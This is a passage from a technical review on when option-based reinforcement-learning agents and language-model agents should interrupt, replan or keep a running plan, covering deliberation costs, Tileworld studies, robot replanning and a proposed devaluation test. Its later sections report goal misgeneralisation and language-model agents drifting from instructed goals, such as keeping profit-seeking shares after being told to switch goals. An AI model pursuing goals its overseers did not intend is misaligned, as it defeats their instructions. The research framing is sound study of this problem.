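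The guarantee no longer holds when the values are inaccurate. Liu and Jing proved that a value-based stopping test can block a better option forever, and noise can cause the opposite problem by making the agent switch options too often. Suppose an agent stands halfway along a corridor with a goal seven moves away in each direction. It arrives in seven moves if it commits to either goal, but if noise decides at every step which goal looks better, it wanders at random and takes 49 moves on average. A run-time margin larger than the noise would prevent this.

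*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends interruption from discounted tasks to tasks where the agent maximises its average reward per step.

### Keeping interrupted options long

Sutton and colleagues analysed a single round of interruption. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options*, repeat it inside a planner. The planner updates its values, makes each option stop in any state where its value is lower than the best option's, and updates the values again with the shortened options. It always applies the test to the original options, so an early mistake doesn't become permanent. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that this converges to the best solution obtainable by stopping the original options earlier, and that in the worst case it converges roughly as fast as ordinary planning.

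With interruption, an option continues only while no other option is better, so repeated interruption breaks long options into short ones. This slows planning, because one-step options spread accurate values by only one state per sweep.

The time-regularised version therefore interrupts only if

Q(s,o) < V(s) − ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps the option has run and ρ(t) is a margin that never grows with t. Their main choice is ρ(t) = λᵗR, with R the largest possible reward per step and λ between 0 and 1. If R is 1 and λ is 0.5, the margin is 0.5 after one step, 0.06 after four and 0.03 after five. An option that is 0.05 worse than the best one would survive for four steps and end on the fifth. With λ = 0.1 it would end on the second. This margin stops options from ending almost immediately but does little to keep them going for long.

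Unlike Leal and colleagues' flexible cost, this margin makes the stopping rule itself depend on t, so an option can continue through a cell on its second step but stop in the same cell on its tenth.

If the planner applied the margin every time it revised its options, it could restore a stretch it had just cut, cut it again in the next round, and repeat this indefinitely. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore apply the margin only to new cuts. Where the previous round already stopped the option, the planner continues it only if continuing is now at least as good as the best alternative.

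With this rule, each round is at least as good as the last, and the planner converges to a local optimum, though it is no longer guaranteed to find a global one. The proof requires the planner to solve for the values completely between revisions.

#### Bus stops and warehouses

In the first experiment, options are bus routes on a city grid. The four routes run north, south, east and west and never stop, so a passenger can't get from home to a new shopping centre. Interruption, with or without the margin, added stops that made the journey possible. With a constant margin of 0.05, the planner found an equally good route with fewer stops. Larger values of λ gave longer options and convergence in fewer rounds.

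In the second experiment, the agent manages a warehouse and can either fill it or order nothing. Each order costs 20 plus 0.2 per unit, and running out of stock costs at least 100. Options again became longer as λ increased, but the solutions became worse. This makes sense because ordering often is already expensive in this task. One order of 100 units costs 40, while ten orders of 10 units each cost 220 in total. The values already include this expense, so an extra margin against stopping counts it twice.

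Mankowitz and colleagues plot these results without listing the scores, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. The planner has a model of the environment in both tasks. An agent that learns its values from experience would also face the noise described above.

### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers measured the tradeoff between persistence and reconsideration before options existed. Their agents committed to goals, called "intentions", and the question was how often to reconsider them. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in a simplified Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear at random. The agent sees the whole grid, heads for one hole at a time, and scores by reaching it before it vanishes. A bold agent finishes its plan before making another, while a cautious one replans before every move. Kinny and Georgeff found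 that the better strategy depended on how fast the world changed.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting on a 20-by-20 grid, and measured the agent's score as a share of the highest possible. They define dynamism, the rate of change, as the number of steps the world takes for each step of the agent, and varied it from 1 to 80. Holes lasted 240 to 960 world steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240. The table converts the averages into the agent's own moves when planning takes no time.

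| Dynamism | Average life of a hole | Average wait for a new hole | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 moves | 150 moves | Bold |
| 28 | 21 moves | 5 moves | About equal |
| 80 | 7.5 moves | 2 moves | Cautious |

Two random cells on this grid are about nine moves apart on average. Bold agents therefore stayed ahead until hole lifetimes fell to about twice the length of a typical trip.

A cautious agent can lose even when planning is free and it can see everything, because these agents pick the nearest hole instead of estimating long-run value. It can therefore leave a good route for a hole that is one move closer. Under the interruption theorem, reconsidering should only help, but the theorem doesn't cover choices based on such a rough measure.

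A cautious agent replans after every move, so if each plan takes four time steps to make, it moves on only one step in five. A bold agent that finishes a nine-move plan before replanning moves on nine steps out of thirteen. In Schut and Wooldridge's tests, slower planning hurt the cautious agent's performance the most.

#### Letting the agent decide

Schut and Wooldridge's own agent chooses when to reconsider. It estimates how many holes have appeared since its last decision, divides the average distance to a cell by that number, and reconsiders if the result is smaller than the distance left to its current target. Suppose the average distance is 10 and the target is 12 moves away. At a dynamism of 80, the agent reconsiders after two moves, when it estimates that about one hole has appeared and it has 10 moves left. At 28, it expects so few new holes that it never reconsiders on the way.

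This agent beat the other two at every rate of change when planning took no time. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent reconsidered sooner as planning became slower, which is the opposite of what a deliberation cost would suggest. They explain that more can change while the agent is planning. Their Tileworld rule also leaves planning time out of the comparison, although their general framework subtracts it, so slower planning affects the rule only by letting more holes appear. A rule that subtracted planning time might have made the agent reconsider later as planning slowed.

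#### When good values are out of reach

Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), compared agents with intentions to one that plans by value. An exact solution is possible only on tiny grids, because an n-by-n Tileworld has n² × 2^(n²) states, which is about a million for a 4-by-4 grid and about 10¹⁶ for a 7-by-7 grid. They therefore used approximations, such as considering only the few nearest holes. These beat the agent with intentions on the 7-by-7 grid but did worse than it on the 20-by-20 grid. Value comparisons are a good reason to drop a goal when the values are nearly right, but a weaker one when the agent had to simplify the problem heavily to compute them.

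*Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* proposes a test that takes almost no computation. The agent should reconsider when some alternative looks valuable enough by a simple measure. In Tileworld, a new hole right next to the agent might trigger reconsideration. The test avoids most of the computation spent on deciding, but the agent will miss alternatives whose value the measure doesn't capture.

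### How often language-model agents should replan

Language-model agents face a version of the same problem, since writing a plan takes far more computation than following one. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) defines the planning advantage as the expected value of acting on a new plan minus the value of keeping the old one. This is the option advantage with its sign reversed. The agent should replan when the planning advantage exceeds the total cost of generating the text, the delay, and the instability from frequent changes of plan. The instability cost is larger when plans are poor.

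They tested this mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. The game pauses while the agent plans, so taking longer to plan does not put it at a disadvantage. The table shows the average reward and the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that the agents generated. The larger model is Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller one is Llama-3.1-8B.

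| Model and training | When it plans | Reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Larger, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Larger, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Smaller, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Smaller, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Smaller, examples first | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
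| Smaller, examples first | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and earned less reward. In a second task, searching for a target in a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often. This fits the instability explanation, although Paglieri and colleagues add that longer inputs may also distract the model.

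The best frequency depended on the model and the task. The smaller model did worse the more it planned, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network search with little or no planning. The four-step result comes from one model in one game, so it is not a general recommendation.

#### Training an agent to choose when to plan

Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, since it tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues instead trained the smaller model in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every two to twelve steps, and then practised with reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, the agent that could plan scored lower than the one that couldn't.

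Early versions penalised frequent planning, among other things, and often produced agents that never planned. In a later test, penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 per token (0.05 and 0.25 for a 50-token plan) made plans rarer and shorter with little effect on the score. Weakening a separate term that kept the model close to its starting point led it to plan once, at the start of the game, and never again. The agents that planned once or never had the opposite problem from options trained without a penalty, which end too soon.

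The trained agent also seemed to drop plans for better reasons. A separate language model judged 41% of the agent's new plans justified, up from 35% before reinforcement learning. It also found that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16%. The judge counted a new plan as justified if the old one was finished, so the two percentages may overlap.

#### Replanning when something goes wrong

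In several studies from 2026, agents reconsider a running option when a trigger fires instead of on a fixed schedule. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent interrupts its current skill when its partner's behaviour contradicts what it expected. It usually replanned only a few times per episode, compared with tens or over a hundred times for agents using other triggers, and scored about as well. Some of the other agents scored higher in individual settings, but none did so consistently.

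*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) finds that on well-defined data tasks, agents that plan the whole job and revise only when necessary are as accurate as agents that plan each step, and use fewer tokens. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), replanning when progress stalled reduced calls to a monitoring model from 57–110 per episode under constant monitoring to 0.2–2. Of the episodes with a replan, 34–61% succeeded. The two approaches are compared only on the number of calls, so the results don't show whether the trigger missed problems that constant monitoring would have caught.

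The cost of replanning can also rise during a task. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes agents whose planning requests carry a growing record of past actions and failures, which makes later requests slower. Its controller decides whether to call the planner and how much text to send. In such a task, a fixed η that was right at the start would be too low later.

#### Robots that act without looking

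Robot controllers often produce a sequence of movements and execute part of it before observing again. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller that replanned after every step solved 33.7 of 64 pushing tasks on average. It solved about 17 when it replanned every four steps and 12.9 when it replanned every six. Compared with replanning every four steps, replanning after every step used 3.8 times as many replans per step and solved about twice as many tasks.

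More computation per plan can sometimes replace frequent replanning. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares one wide search at the start with repeated narrow ones. On a pushing task, the single wide search succeeded in 67.4% of episodes and the repeated searches in 36.1%. In a maze, the repeated searches had the higher success rate, 89.6% compared with 77.1%, and used about a fifth as many candidate plans.

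In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to decide how many movements to execute before replanning. They add it to a base model that outputs 50 movements at a time. The network starts at 15 and then repeatedly chooses whether to continue or stop, much like the coin toss with probability β. They write that rewarding success alone pushes the network to replan too often, which is option collapse in another setting.

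Their remedy is to multiply the reward for a success by a factor that depends on the number of calls to the base model. A success with half as many calls as the fixed 50-step schedule earns 1.42, one with the same number earns 1, and one with twice as many earns 0.82. A failure always earns 0, and no success can earn less than 0.7. A failed attempt can therefore never score higher than a successful one by saving calls, whatever the scale of the task's rewards, which an ordinary deliberation cost does not guarantee.

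Success across 50 simulated tasks rose from 89.9% to 93.9%. On a real robot, it rose from 74% to 92% for grasping a bottle and from 44% to 84% for hanging a mug. Timing mattered even without extra replanning. When Xu and colleagues kept the 50-step schedule and shifted only its start, average success ranged from 82.5% with the worst shift for each task to 93.7% with the best. Replanning just before a delicate movement helps more than replanning at a random moment.

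### What carries over to options

The robot results overstate how much an option agent would gain from stopping more often. A robot partway through a sequence of movements is acting on an old observation, so replanning also gives it a new one. An option's sub-policy already sees the current state at every step. The Crafter agents are closer to options in this respect, because they receive a new observation before each action even when they keep their plan.

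Choosing an option also differs from writing a plan. An option agent has a fixed set of options and a stored value for each, so it can check whether switching is worthwhile before it switches. A language model usually has to write a new plan to find out what it contains, and the new plan may be worse than the old one, so frequent replanning can hurt even when the old plan was mediocre. An option agent has this problem only to the extent that its stored values are wrong, so the best replanning interval in Crafter can't be used to decide how long an option should last.

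The argument about costs does apply to plans. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an agent whose plan has partly failed and who can patch it, write a new one, or give up. Patching is best when the damage is limited and replanning when it is extensive, but the agent should give up if the goal is no longer worth the cost. If replanning has no cost and nobody else relies on the old plan, the agent in this model has no reason to keep it. The option agent that loses nothing by stopping at every step is in the same position.

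Tewari adds a cost for each change that other people or agents have to adjust to. Suppose a new plan changes seven actions, while a patched plan changes two, takes the same effort and is worth 0.10 less. The patched plan is the better choice if the cost per change is above 0.02, because it makes five fewer changes. Such a cost could apply to Han and colleagues' taxis, which broadcast their options to one another. This cost depends on what changes, so a penalty on every stop would be a poor substitute.

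Tewari also shows when an agent should skip measuring the damage, which is useful only if the result could change the decision. If the damage is nearly always extensive and replanning is the better response to it, the agent should replan without checking. Likewise, if an event nearly always makes an option agent's running option useless, such as its target disappearing, the designer can make that event end the option directly. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software for language agents, which needs to record why a commitment is still active and which event would end it.

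### Choosing a rule

Nobody has compared all of these rules on one set of options, so the table below combines the theorem with results from quite different agents. "Fast" means the best option often changes before the running one would normally end. A designer can test the chosen rule by running the delay protocol described earlier on copies of the same trained agent.

| Rate of change | Cost of choosing again | State of the values | Rule to try first |
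|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or fast | Negligible | Accurate | Interrupt whenever Q(s,o) is below V(s) |
| Slow or fast | Known and significant | Accurate, including later costs | Interrupt when the shortfall exceeds the cost |
| Slow | Negligible | Noisy | Interrupt when the shortfall exceeds the usual noise |
| Slow | High | Noisy or out of date | Finish the option, with a time limit in case it gets stuck |
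| Fast | Negligible | Rough but up to date | Choose again every step or every few steps |
| Fast | High | Rough or out of date | Choose again when a cheap signal shows that something relevant has changed |

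## Whether trained commitment amounts to a persistent subgoal

If an agent keeps walking to a doorway that is no longer useful, reaching the doorway can look like one of its goals. A deliberation cost can produce this behaviour without creating such a goal, because it only makes stopping less attractive. To find out which explanation is right, an evaluator has to change the doorway's value and see how the agent responds.

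### Where the persistence could come from

The margin-only rule biases the agent's stopping decisions toward keeping the current option. The critic can correctly rate another option 0.015 higher, and the agent will still keep the current one because the difference is within the margin.

The full-cost rule changes the reward, so continuing an option can be the best choice by the agent's own values. For a fixed set of options, Harb and colleagues call a policy over options η-optimal if it maximises expected return minus η times the expected deliberation. An η-optimal agent that continues an option is therefore not making a mistake by the standard of its training.

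An agent that represented the doorway as its end would have something inside it that stands for the doorway, such as a high value attached to being there, and would choose actions because they lead there. Older methods built in such ends by giving each option its own reward for reaching a subgoal. Bacon and colleagues object that this ignores how a change to one option affects the rest of the task.

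### Reasons to call it a subgoal

The designer penalises the agent for stopping an option, regardless of what the option now contributes. The agent incurs the same penalty η for dropping North whether North no longer leads anywhere useful or is the only way to the goal.

The persistence can also outlast the penalty. At each step, a trained agent ends its current option with probability β, regardless of the current value of η. If the designer sets η to zero without further training, an option that ran for twenty steps on average will still do so. Further training would undo this, but only slowly if β is already close to 0.

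Finally, the behaviour looks purposeful because North gets the agent to the doorway from anywhere in the room and recovers from failed moves on the way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to measure this by comparing how well a path fits an agent pursuing some reward with how well it fits an arbitrary policy. In the paper's grid test, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed.

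An agent following the North option would probably pass this test too, but so would an agent that stopped in every cell and picked North again each time, because its path would be identical. The test can show that an agent is heading toward a particular place, but not whether a penalty on stopping contributes to that.

### Reasons not to

A subgoal is a particular thing to reach, and the penalty does not specify one. It applies to every option alike, and the agent gets no reward for arriving at the doorway, where it usually incurs the penalty. With β at 0.95 in the doorway and η = 0.02, arriving there with North running incurs an average penalty of 0.019. An option that circled the room forever would never incur the penalty.

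The option North heads for the doorway because its sub-policy learned that going there led to reward. The deliberation cost only makes North less likely to terminate. An agent that has the doorway as a goal should also look for another way there if North fails, and a low termination probability β does not make it do so. Someone who defines subgoals purely by behaviour could reply that direction and persistence are enough, but this difference would appear in the agent's behaviour when the situation changed.

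An option with a low β also terminates under the wrong conditions. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. In the strictest version, the agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. Suppose a wall now blocks the doorway itself. An agent committed in this sense would give up once it knew about the wall, but with β at 0.05, North would keep pushing against it for twenty steps on average. In the open maze, the same β could end North by chance one step short of the doorway.

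### Slow by the task's reward, optimal by the trained one

A full-cost agent may accept a delay of about six moves to avoid three charges of 0.02. If those charges don't correspond to any real cost, the agent gives up the option too late to maximise the task's reward, but its choice is optimal under the penalised reward.

The fault then lies in the reward rather than in the learning, and better training would make this agent hold on more reliably.

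The margin-only rule cannot be defended this way, because it can keep an option even when switching would be better under both the task reward and the penalised reward.

### Bratman on commitment

When deciding takes significant time or effort, some persistence is rational even after a better option appears. The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* gives the best-known account of this, treating intentions as elements of partial plans. Someone who intends to go to the library this afternoon will normally go, and won't reconsider without a new reason. They will also reason from the intention, for example by working out which bus to take. People need this stability because they don't have time to reconsider everything at every moment.

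Like an intention, an option with a low β controls the agent's actions and resists replacement. But an option-critic agent doesn't use the fact that North is running to work out how to reach the doorway or to rule out choices that would conflict with going there. An intention should also give way when the agent learns a relevant new fact, whereas a learned β responds to a new fact only if the state includes it and training has made β depend on it.

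Bratman also raised a problem, now known as bootstrapping, for the idea that intentions are reasons. If deciding to do something created a new reason to do it, people could make a bad choice right just by making it. A deliberation cost comes close to this, because it gives continuing North an advantage of η over switching merely because North is already running. If stopping has a real cost, that advantage is legitimate, just as a cancellation fee is a legitimate reason to keep a booking. If η is only a device, the designer has given the agent a reason that has no basis in the task.

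In a later paper on the stability of intention, Bratman discusses a two-tier view, on which we judge habits of reconsideration by their long-run results and individual decisions by whether they come from a good habit. He prefers a restricted approach for reflective people, but conjectures that the unrestricted two-tier view may suit the design of an artificial planner with limited resources. On that view, a designer should judge η by results over all the agent's episodes, and a single late switch doesn't show that η was badly chosen.

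### A devaluation test for options

Researchers in animal learning ask a similar question about a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it expects food that it wants, or out of habit. Researchers test this with outcome devaluation, in which they make the food worthless to the rat, for example by letting it eat its fill, and then let it press the lever without receiving any. The rat should stop pressing if it acts for the food and continue if it acts from habit.

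*Navigation through the complex world* reports that animals often keep responding after extensive training. The evidence in people is weaker. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits through overtraining.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the devaluation test for AI agents. The agent first learns to earn a reward. The experimenter then sets that reward to zero in a separate phase and tests the agent without feedback, so that it learns nothing during the test. The test proposed below adapts their idea to options, and its results are predictions from the learning rules.

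#### Making the doorway worthless

In a version of Four Rooms where moves never fail, the option North leads from the upper-left corner to the doorway between the two upper rooms, and the option South leads through the two lower rooms to the goal. North followed by East reaches the goal in 14 moves, and South reaches it in 20. The evaluator then walls off the far side of the upper doorway. North works as well as before, but it now ends at a dead end. Taking North and then South takes 28 moves and is worth 0.762, while South alone is worth 0.826.

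The critic's values need to reflect this change before the test starts. If the critic learned only that the doorway had lost its value, its stored value for North in the corner would stay the same, and the agent would walk to the doorway even if it had been trained without a penalty. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a similar distinction in theories of the brain, which link habits to stored values and goal-directed behaviour to a model of what actions lead to. The evaluator should therefore recompute the critic's values throughout the walled maze, using the same reward as in training, and leave the sub-policies unchanged.

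The test also needs an agent known to have a represented end. The evaluator can create one by training it without a deliberation cost but with a once-per-episode bonus of 0.1 for entering the doorway. For this agent, visiting the doorway first is worth about 0.856 even after the wall goes up, so it should still go there. The two penalised agents have η = 0.1, which is larger than North's shortfall in every cell on the way to the doorway.

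#### What each explanation predicts

The table shows whether each agent should go to the doorway in the walled maze.

| Test | Biased stopping rule | Changed reward | Represented end |
|---|---|---|---|
| North is running and β is frozen | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| North is running and β has retrained in the walled maze | Usually | No | Yes |
| The evaluator stops North without charge and the agent chooses again | No | No | Yes |
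| The evaluator disables North, but another option leads to the doorway | No | No | Yes |

The frozen test comes closest to the animal experiment, but it can't distinguish between the explanations. A frozen β is no longer updated by the critic, so both penalised agents usually continue the option regardless of the doorway's value.

The two penalties have different effects when β is retrained. The margin-only rule still favours continuing, because North's shortfall is at most about 0.066. Under the full-cost rule, going to the doorway only postpones the charge for stopping. Continuing is worth about 0.669 after the charge, and stopping at once is worth about 0.726, so β rises.

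The forced stop distinguishes an agent that is reluctant to stop from one that is pursuing a goal. Once North has stopped without a penalty, neither penalised agent has any reason to pick it again, but the agent with the bonus does. Disabling North then rules out the possibility that the agent merely overvalues that option. The evaluator should also run all four tests without the wall, to confirm that each agent goes to the doorway when doing so is useful.

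#### A habit of continuing

Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour in such simple tasks reveals little, because an agent can solve them in many ways, so they intervene inside the agent. If excess habit explains why an agent keeps responding, this persistence should appear only after long training, the agent should still encode which response earns which outcome, and silencing the pathway from cue to response should make the agent sensitive to the outcome again.

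A margin-only agent should show the same pattern, because β falls further the longer it trains with the margin. If β were 0.1 in every cell, North would take the agent all the way to the worthless doorway in 53% of frozen tests. The figure would be 94% with β at 0.01, and under 2% at the starting value of 0.5. The critic's values would be correct throughout, so if the evaluator replaced β with interruption, which acts on those values, the agent would drop North immediately.

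This agent is therefore better described as having a habit of continuing than as having a persistent subgoal. For option-critic with a separate table entry for each cell, this follows from the algorithm. The policy over options depends only on the option values, so the agent will head for the doorway only if the options that lead there have higher values.

### Comparison with goal misgeneralisation

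Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designer rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

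The Keys and Chests experiment comes closer to a persistent subgoal. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys had no use. It did this without any penalty on stopping.

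Over-commitment under the full-cost rule differs from misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues note that a misgeneralising agent scores poorly on its training reward in the new conditions. A full-cost agent whose η matches no real cost scores well on its training reward but behaves in an unintended way, which means its reward is misspecified.

Another of their tests, in which they made the wall at the end of CoinRun permeable, is a closer parallel to the biased stopping rule. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Trained behaviour can therefore conflict with the agent's own value estimates even without a deliberation cost.

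#### Why more varied training may not help

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that two goals can be indistinguishable in training and still lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still be nearly optimal in training if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. For example, if the wall were present in 1% of training episodes, an agent that always visited the doorway first would lose only about 0.0006 per episode from the detours.

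They propose training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. They prove that this works with ideal training, and in their experiments it reduced the problem but did not always remove it. It would help less with a biased stopping rule. With η = 0.1, each detour falls within the margin, so β would stay low however often the agent met the wall. More such episodes could teach the policy over options not to pick North, but could not teach the agent to drop North once that option was running.

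#### Goals that persist through later training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Of these, 96 trained on one object and then on another. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, they still favoured features of the first goal, even those the second goal lacked. Their choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the others.

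This is the best evidence here that a trained agent can keep valuing something after the reward for it is gone. It is weaker evidence about devaluation, because the old goal was absent from the second stage, so the agents had no chance to learn that reaching it no longer earned anything. Each agent also had only one random seed, and all used the same kind of network.

Language-model agents can also hold on to a temporary goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told agents managing a simulated investment fund to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then to minimise emissions. Longer profit phases led to more deviation from the final goal. The agents deviated more by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. Follow-up tests suggested that they were partly copying the pattern of their earlier actions.

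Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*, with profit as the final goal. Most models recognised when to switch. But when they took over from a weaker model that had failed to switch, several put new money into profitable shares without selling the old ones. Like a margin-only agent, they seemed to have the right information but didn't fully act on it. The resemblance is only in behaviour, since both sets of experiments gave the agents their goals in written instructions and neither trained them with a penalty for stopping.

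#### Evidence and argument

Experiments support the claims that deliberation costs make options last longer, that agents can pursue a means after it stops being useful, and that early goals can survive later training. The link between the first claim and the other two has been argued for but not tested. No misgeneralisation experiment penalised agents for stopping an option, and the deliberation-cost experiments never made an option's endpoint worthless while leaving its sub-policy intact.

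The conclusion that a penalty creates a habit of continuing is firm for agents with separate table entries, because it follows from their update rules. It is less certain for large networks, whose shared layers might come to represent a doorway as a goal for other reasons. It may not hold at all for language-model agents such as those of Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, which write each subgoal in words. Because these agents already represent the subgoal, a penalty for replacing it too early could produce something much closer to a persistent subgoal.
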